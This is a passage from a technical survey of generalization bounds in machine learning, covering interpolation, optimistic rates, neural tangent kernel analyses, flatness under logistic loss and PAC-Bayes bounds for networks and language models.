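where $\gamma$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. The bound is one-sided, and the reversed vector doesn't affect it because its training error is not zero.

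The proof replaces a random matrix by two random vectors. Let $u$ be the vector $w-w^*$ after rescaling the inputs to unit variance, so that $R(w)=\sigma^2+\|u\|^2$. Fitting the sample means that $Zu=\xi$ for a matrix $Z$ of independent standard normal variables, where $\xi$ now denotes the vector of all $n$ errors. Gordon's comparison inequality for Gaussian processes bounds the largest risk under this constraint by the largest risk under a simpler one,

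$$\big\|\,\|u\|\,G-\xi\,\big\|\le H\cdot u,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are standard normal vectors. Since $G$ and $\xi$ are nearly orthogonal, the square of the left side is about $n(\|u\|^2+\sigma^2)=nR(w)$. The square of the right side is at most about $B^2E\|x\|^2$ over the whole ball.

It remains to find how long an interpolator has to be. Koehler and colleagues show that the shortest one has length at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/E\|x\|^2}$, which gives

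$$R(\hat w)\le\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{E\|x\|^2}n}\Big)^2$$

up to factors that tend to 1. The norm needed to memorise the noise grows with $n$, but it contributes exactly $\sigma^2$, which is the part of the risk that nobody can avoid. Overfitting is harmless if the second term vanishes and the irrelevant directions are numerous enough, relative to $n$, for $v$ to be spread thinly. A few high-variance directions can be exempt from both requirements, at the cost of a correction of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ of them.

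In the example, the leading term computed from the interpolator's actual length is 0.26, and the true risk is 0.253. But the bound also includes a correction, and with the constant from Koehler and colleagues' proof, $\gamma$ exceeds 1 at 95% confidence, so their theorem doesn't apply. A later version with a smaller constant gives a bound of about 0.49. A test set of 1,000 fresh examples would give an upper limit of about 0.27.

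The result is consistent with Bartlett and Long's theorem that bounds computed from the fitted function alone must fail. Koehler and colleagues point out that the bounds in that theorem use neither the training error nor the noise level. Bartlett and Long's proof also relies on distributions with repeated inputs, which the assumption of normal inputs excludes.

The argument works for any norm. Koehler and colleagues prove that the risk of the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights converges to the lowest possible risk in a setting with irrelevant features, but the number of features must grow faster than exponentially in the number of examples $n$. For $n = 100$, $e^n$ is about $10^{43}$.

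### Optimistic rates

Practical training usually stops before the training error is exactly zero. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extend the result to every training error at once. Up to lower-order terms, with high probability every $w$ satisfies

$$R(w)\le\Big(\sqrt{R_n(w)}+\|w\|\sqrt{\frac{E\|x\|^2}n}\Big)^2.$$

Earlier work gave a bound of this shape, called an optimistic rate because it improves when the training error is small, but with a hidden factor of $200{,}000\log^3n$. Here the factor is 1. This matters when the labels contain noise and the predictor fits them, because the second term alone is then about $\sigma^2$, so even a factor of 2 would stop the bound from reaching the best possible risk.

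If we halve $v$ in the example, the training error is 0.0625 and the bound's leading term is 0.27, compared with 0.26 when we fitted all the noise. The true risk is between 0.25 and 0.253 in both cases. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues prove that, under the conditions for harmless overfitting, least squares converges to the lowest possible risk for any norm limit of at least $\|w^*\|$. They also simulated a case with 600 examples and 20 times as many coordinates. As they weakened the penalty, the training error and the norm changed a great deal, but the risk stayed roughly flat once the norm exceeded $\|w^*\|$, and the bound stayed close to the risk.

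The bound is less sharp when the number of coordinates $D$ is comparable to $n$. For these cases, they replace the norm term by the Gaussian width of a neighbourhood, which is a local Rademacher complexity up to scaling. The Gaussian width of a set is the expected largest inner product of its members with a standard normal vector. For ordinary least squares with $D<n$, the neighbourhood of excess risk $r^2$ has width about $r\sqrt D$, and the bound becomes

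$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+r^2}-r\sqrt{D/n}\le\sqrt{R_n(w)}.$$

The left side is minimised at $r^2=\sigma^2\frac{D/n}{1-D/n}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{1-D/n}$. The training error of least squares is about $\sigma^2(1-D/n)$, so only this value of $r$ satisfies the inequality. With half as many coordinates as examples, this gives an excess risk of $\sigma^2$, which is the true value, whereas the critical-radius argument gives only its order.

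Even this calculation has limited accuracy. In the proportional setting, there are always weight vectors whose training error is within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the minimum but whose risk is higher by order $n^{-1/4}$. A bound that uses only the training error can't distinguish them from the least-squares solution.

These theorems assume normal inputs and a correct linear model. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) weakens the assumption on the labels and covers linear classification with the squared hinge loss, but still requires normal inputs. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) covers losses whose square root changes at most in proportion to the change in the prediction. Its applications include ReLU regression, low-rank matrix sensing and networks that depend on the input through a single direction. It also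 gives an example in which results for normal data do not hold for non-normal data. Koehler and colleagues list deep networks as an open challenge.

### Networks that stay near their starting weights

For deep networks, the closest thing to a complete theorem restricts training to a small region around the random starting weights $W_0$. There the network is almost linear in its weights,

$$f_W(x)\approx f_{W_0}(x)+\nabla f_{W_0}(x)\cdot(W-W_0),$$

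and gradient descent behaves like a linear method with the kernel $K(x,x')=\nabla f_{W_0}(x)\cdot\nabla f_{W_0}(x')$, the neural tangent kernel. As the layers get wider, this random kernel approaches a fixed one.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) quantify the comparison for squared-error regression in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*. The inputs lie on a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and the labels lie in $[-1,1]$. The network has $L$ hidden layers of $m$ units each, a smooth bounded activation such as tanh, and a fixed output layer that makes its initial output zero.

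A short calculation shows why the weights stay close to $W_0$. The initial loss, half the mean squared label, is at most 1/2. A gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta/2$ times the squared gradient norm, so the squared norms along the whole path add up to at most about $1/\eta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights after $T$ steps are within about $\sqrt{\eta T}$ of $W_0$. Spread over many weights, this is a small change to each. Zhou, Wang and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the trained network and the limiting kernel method is at most of order

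$$C^L\,\frac{d\,(\eta T)^4}m$$

up to logarithms, where $C$ depends on the activation.

Known guarantees for kernel methods then carry over. The parameter $\beta$ measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and $\gamma\le1$ measures how rich the kernel's function space is. If $2\beta+\gamma>1$, gradient descent stopped after about $n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ steps has an excess risk of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate under these conditions. The stopping time localises the analysis by controlling how far the weights can move. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, attains the same rate on average over its random choices, with a smaller step size and more steps.

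The width must be at least of order $C^Ld\,n^{(2\beta+4)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ for gradient descent. For stochastic gradient descent, the numerator of the exponent is $2\beta+5$. With $\beta=1/2$, $\gamma=1$ and 10,000 examples, the excess risk is of order 0.01 and gradient descent takes about 100 steps, but each layer needs $10^{10}$ units before multiplying by $C^Ld$. If we use the network as a classifier, then without a noise condition the comparison inequality for squared error gives a bound of about 0.14 on the 0-1 excess risk.

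Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested the approximation on a regression problem with five inputs and widths from 64 to 512. As the width grew, the difference between the network and the kernel method shrank, and their test errors moved closer together. This supports the approximation at widths far smaller than the theorem requires. They state that their analysis does not cover networks that learn new features, whose hidden layers change substantially during training.

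Other proofs let the weights move further but restrict the architecture. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an approach for networks made of many small subnetworks in parallel, trained by projected gradient descent, which keeps the weights within bounds. The proof compares the trained network with a network constructed to approximate the target, rather than with an empirical risk minimiser that nobody can compute. The result includes approximation, estimation and optimisation error.

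### Complexity of a single update

Another way to account for the algorithm is to measure the updates it can make. In *Learning in the Right Directions*, Rana, Das and colleagues (2026) fix the current weights and consider the next step. The optimiser draws a batch of $B$ examples, computes their average gradient $h$ and turns it into an update direction $u$. Plain gradient descent uses $u=h$, while Adam rescales each coordinate using past gradients.

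Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of directions that an optimiser can produce from the plausible batch gradients, and let $\zeta(Z)$ be the difference between the gradient on one example and the true mean gradient $g$. Rana and colleagues define the directional Rademacher complexity as

$$\mathfrak R^{\text{dir}}=E\sup_{u\in\mathcal U}\Big|\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\sigma_i\,\zeta(Z_i)\cdot u\Big|,$$

with random signs $\sigma_i$. If $|\zeta(Z)\cdot u|\le M$ for all these directions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every direction in $\mathcal U$ satisfies

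$$|(h-g)\cdot u|\le2\,\mathfrak R^{\text{dir}}+M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}B}.$$

The direction chosen from the batch is therefore covered too, if the batch gradient is one of the plausible gradients. Together with a bound on the curvature, this guarantees that one step decreases the true risk.

The theorem requires a batch independent of everything before it. Once training reuses its examples, the theorem applies only to the training loss, so it doesn't bound the risk of the finished network. Sachs and colleagues had already bounded generalisation in 2023, using the Rademacher complexity of classes that depend on the algorithm and the data.

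Rana and colleagues computed the complexity exactly for a network with three weights and a distribution on four data points. Across six settings with 1,024 paired runs each, the optimiser with the lower average complexity also had the lower average loss at 86.5% to 98.4% of the steps. However, they had chosen these settings partly because the two rankings agreed late in training in preliminary runs, which weakens this evidence.

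They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, by training about 16 million added weights. Every ten steps, their method switched to whichever optimiser had the larger measured improvement minus an estimated complexity penalty. After 100 updates, its loss was 1.087 per token, compared with 1.167 for Adam and 1.294 for stochastic gradient descent. They ran five seeds but report no uncertainty intervals, and the measured loss does not measure performance on new text.

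### Flat solutions

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle only where the loss surface is not too curved. Near a minimum, in a direction with second derivative $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the distance grows if $\lambda>2/\eta$. The natural restricted set is therefore the networks at which the largest second derivative of the training loss is at most $2/\eta$. Earlier work proved that, for squared error and networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a single input, networks in this set cannot overfit.

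Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that this fails for the logistic loss. For $n$ evenly spaced inputs and any labels, even random ones, they construct a network whose scores at the training inputs are $+M$ or $-M$, with signs matching the labels. The largest second derivative of the loss at this network is at most of order $(n^2M+1)e^{-M}$. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as a correctly signed score grows, so confident correct predictions on the training data make the loss surface flat whether or not the network generalises. With $n=100$ and $M=30$, the expression is about $3\times10^{-8}$.

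Flatness is still informative where the network is uncertain, because the second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is 0.2 at a score of 1 but 0.00005 at a score of 10. If many training inputs have small scores, a flat solution can't change its slope much between them. Qiao and Wang use this to prove an excess logistic risk of order $n^{-2/5}$, up to logarithms, on an interval inside the region where the true log-odds are moderate. The rate is the best possible for functions whose total change of slope is bounded, and it holds for any number of hidden units. At 400 examples, $n^{-2/5}$ is 0.09 before constants.

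The theorem also assumes that the scores are bounded, that the true log-odds belong to the smooth class, and that the training loss on the interval is no higher than that of the true log-odds. The excess risk over the whole range must already tend to zero, at any speed, so flatness makes the convergence faster but does not establish it. This last assumption holds, for example, if the weights grow more slowly than $n$. The risk in the theorem is an average over the training inputs with fresh labels. Qiao and Wang do not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution that satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

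In the experiments, with 400 hidden units and between 80 and 400 examples, step sizes near 1 gave simple functions close to the truth, while a step size of 0.01 led to overfitting. With ten examples and coin-toss labels, a step size of 1 also led to overfitting. The network fitted every label with growing confidence over 100,000 steps, and the largest second derivative fell towards zero, as the construction predicts.

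### PAC-Bayes bounds

The methods above describe a set in advance. PAC-Bayes bounds assign a cost to every distribution over predictors, depending on how far it is from a distribution $\pi$ fixed before seeing the data, called the prior. After training we may choose any other distribution $Q$. Let $R(Q)$ be the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from $Q$, and $R_n(Q)$ its average training error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

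$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_n(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}n.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(Q/\pi)$ under $Q$, and $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)$ is the same divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means $a$ and $b$.

For a fixed classifier $h$, the average of $\exp\{n\,\mathrm{kl}(R_n(h)\|R(h))\}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. This average is still at most $2\sqrt n$ after also averaging over $h$ drawn from $\pi$, because $\pi$ doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over $\pi$ alone is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample. For any function $g$, the mean of $g$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)$ plus the logarithm of the mean of $e^g$ under $\pi$. Taking $g=n\,\mathrm{kl}$ and using the convexity of kl gives the bound.

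If $Q$ picks one classifier $h$ with certainty, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(h))$. With $N$ equally weighted classifiers this is $\log N$, as in the finite-class bound. For compression, we give prior weight $2^{-b}$ to a classifier that some fixed code describes in $b$ bits, so the divergence is $b\log2$. If a classifier fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the bound guarantees an error below 10% with 95% confidence only when the classifier's description has at most about 7,600 bits, just under a kilobyte. The 11 million weights of ResNet-18, stored with 32 bits each, take about 350 million bits.

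Random weights can give a better bound than exact ones. If $\pi$ and $Q$ are normal with standard deviation $s$ for each weight, centred at the starting weights $W_0$ and the trained weights $W$ respectively, the divergence is $\|W-W_0\|^2/(2s^2)$. It is smaller when the trained weights are closer to the starting weights, and when the solution is flat, because $s$ can then be large without raising the training error much.

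Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this idea in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the centre and spread of every weight to minimise the bound. For a network with 600 hidden units, about 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images, the divergence was 5,144. The randomised network had a training error of 0.028 and a test error of 0.034, and the bound on its true error was 0.161. The upper bound on the network's VC dimension was 26 million, too large to give any guarantee.

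### Priors that depend on the data

A prior centred at random starting weights wastes most of its probability on useless networks. The prior must not depend on the sample in the bound, but it may depend on the unknown distribution. One localised prior reweights $\pi$ by $e^{-\lambda R(h)}$ for some $\lambda>0$ and so concentrates on predictors with low true risk. Nobody can compute it, but we can bound the divergence from it. If $Q$ reweights $\pi$ by the observable quantity $e^{-\lambda R_n(h)}$ and $\pi_\lambda$ denotes the localised prior, then

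$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi_\lambda)\le\lambda\Big(E_Q[R-R_n]-E_{\pi_\lambda}[R-R_n]\Big).$$

The size of the class affects the bound only through these two average fluctuations. This is a smooth version of the neighbourhoods of nearly optimal classifiers in the local theory, with $1/\lambda$ acting as the radius.

A simpler method is to split the sample. We train a network on the first part, centre the prior at the result, continue training on all the data, and evaluate the bound on the second part only. Suppose that in Dziugaite and Roy's problem, using half of the images for the prior reduced the divergence to 100, and the training error on the other half was still 0.028. The bound would then be 0.045 instead of 0.161, even though it uses half as many examples.

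Training the prior on part of the data tightens the bound considerably in practice. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error of networks that were trained in a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights and then compressed. With a prior fixed in advance, the bound was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. With a prior trained on part of the data, it was 16.6% and 40.9%. Much of this improvement comes from what the prior learns from the first part of the data, and the remaining examples act almost like a test set. If the posterior $Q$ equals the prior $\pi$, the divergence is zero and the bound is exactly a held-out guarantee, slightly looser than the binomial one.

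Bounds for language models are still far from the true loss. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights) and proved that its loss on new text is at most about 12.1 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and an ordinary model of this size has a loss of roughly 4.5. A 2024 successor, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treats tokens rather than whole documents as examples and obtains non-vacuous bounds for compressed models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those bounds apply to newly sampled next tokens that follow contexts from the training text, not to new documents.

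### What a test set can and cannot replace

In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the PAC-Bayes bound on the randomised network's error was 0.161. The binomial calculation, using 10,000 test images, gives an upper limit of about 0.037 for the same network. For the original network, which a practitioner would use, the test error was 0.018 and the binomial limit is about 0.020. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't apply to the original network. A guarantee for a compressed classifier extends to the deployed one if we add the probability that the two disagree, which we can estimate from fresh unlabelled inputs.

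A small divergence or a short description certifies that the sample was large enough for the predictor that training found. The bound takes that predictor as given, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent found a compressible network on real labels when the same architecture can fit random ones.

A test set usually needs only 1,000 to 10,000 examples, but these cannot be used for training. The binomial limit also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. If we compare 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 examples, we need a union bound, which gives a Hoeffding deviation of 0.023. This is still far smaller than the gap of 0.13 in the PAC-Bayes result.

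Theoretical bounds provide information that a test set cannot. A test set estimates the risk of one trained predictor, while the formula for interpolators gives the risk at other sample sizes and shows which properties of the inputs affect it. The formula also covers every interpolator of similar length, so it still applies if the optimiser doesn't find the shortest one. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all distributions $Q$ at once, so we can minimise it during training and keep the guarantee, whereas a test set becomes training data if we minimise the error on it.
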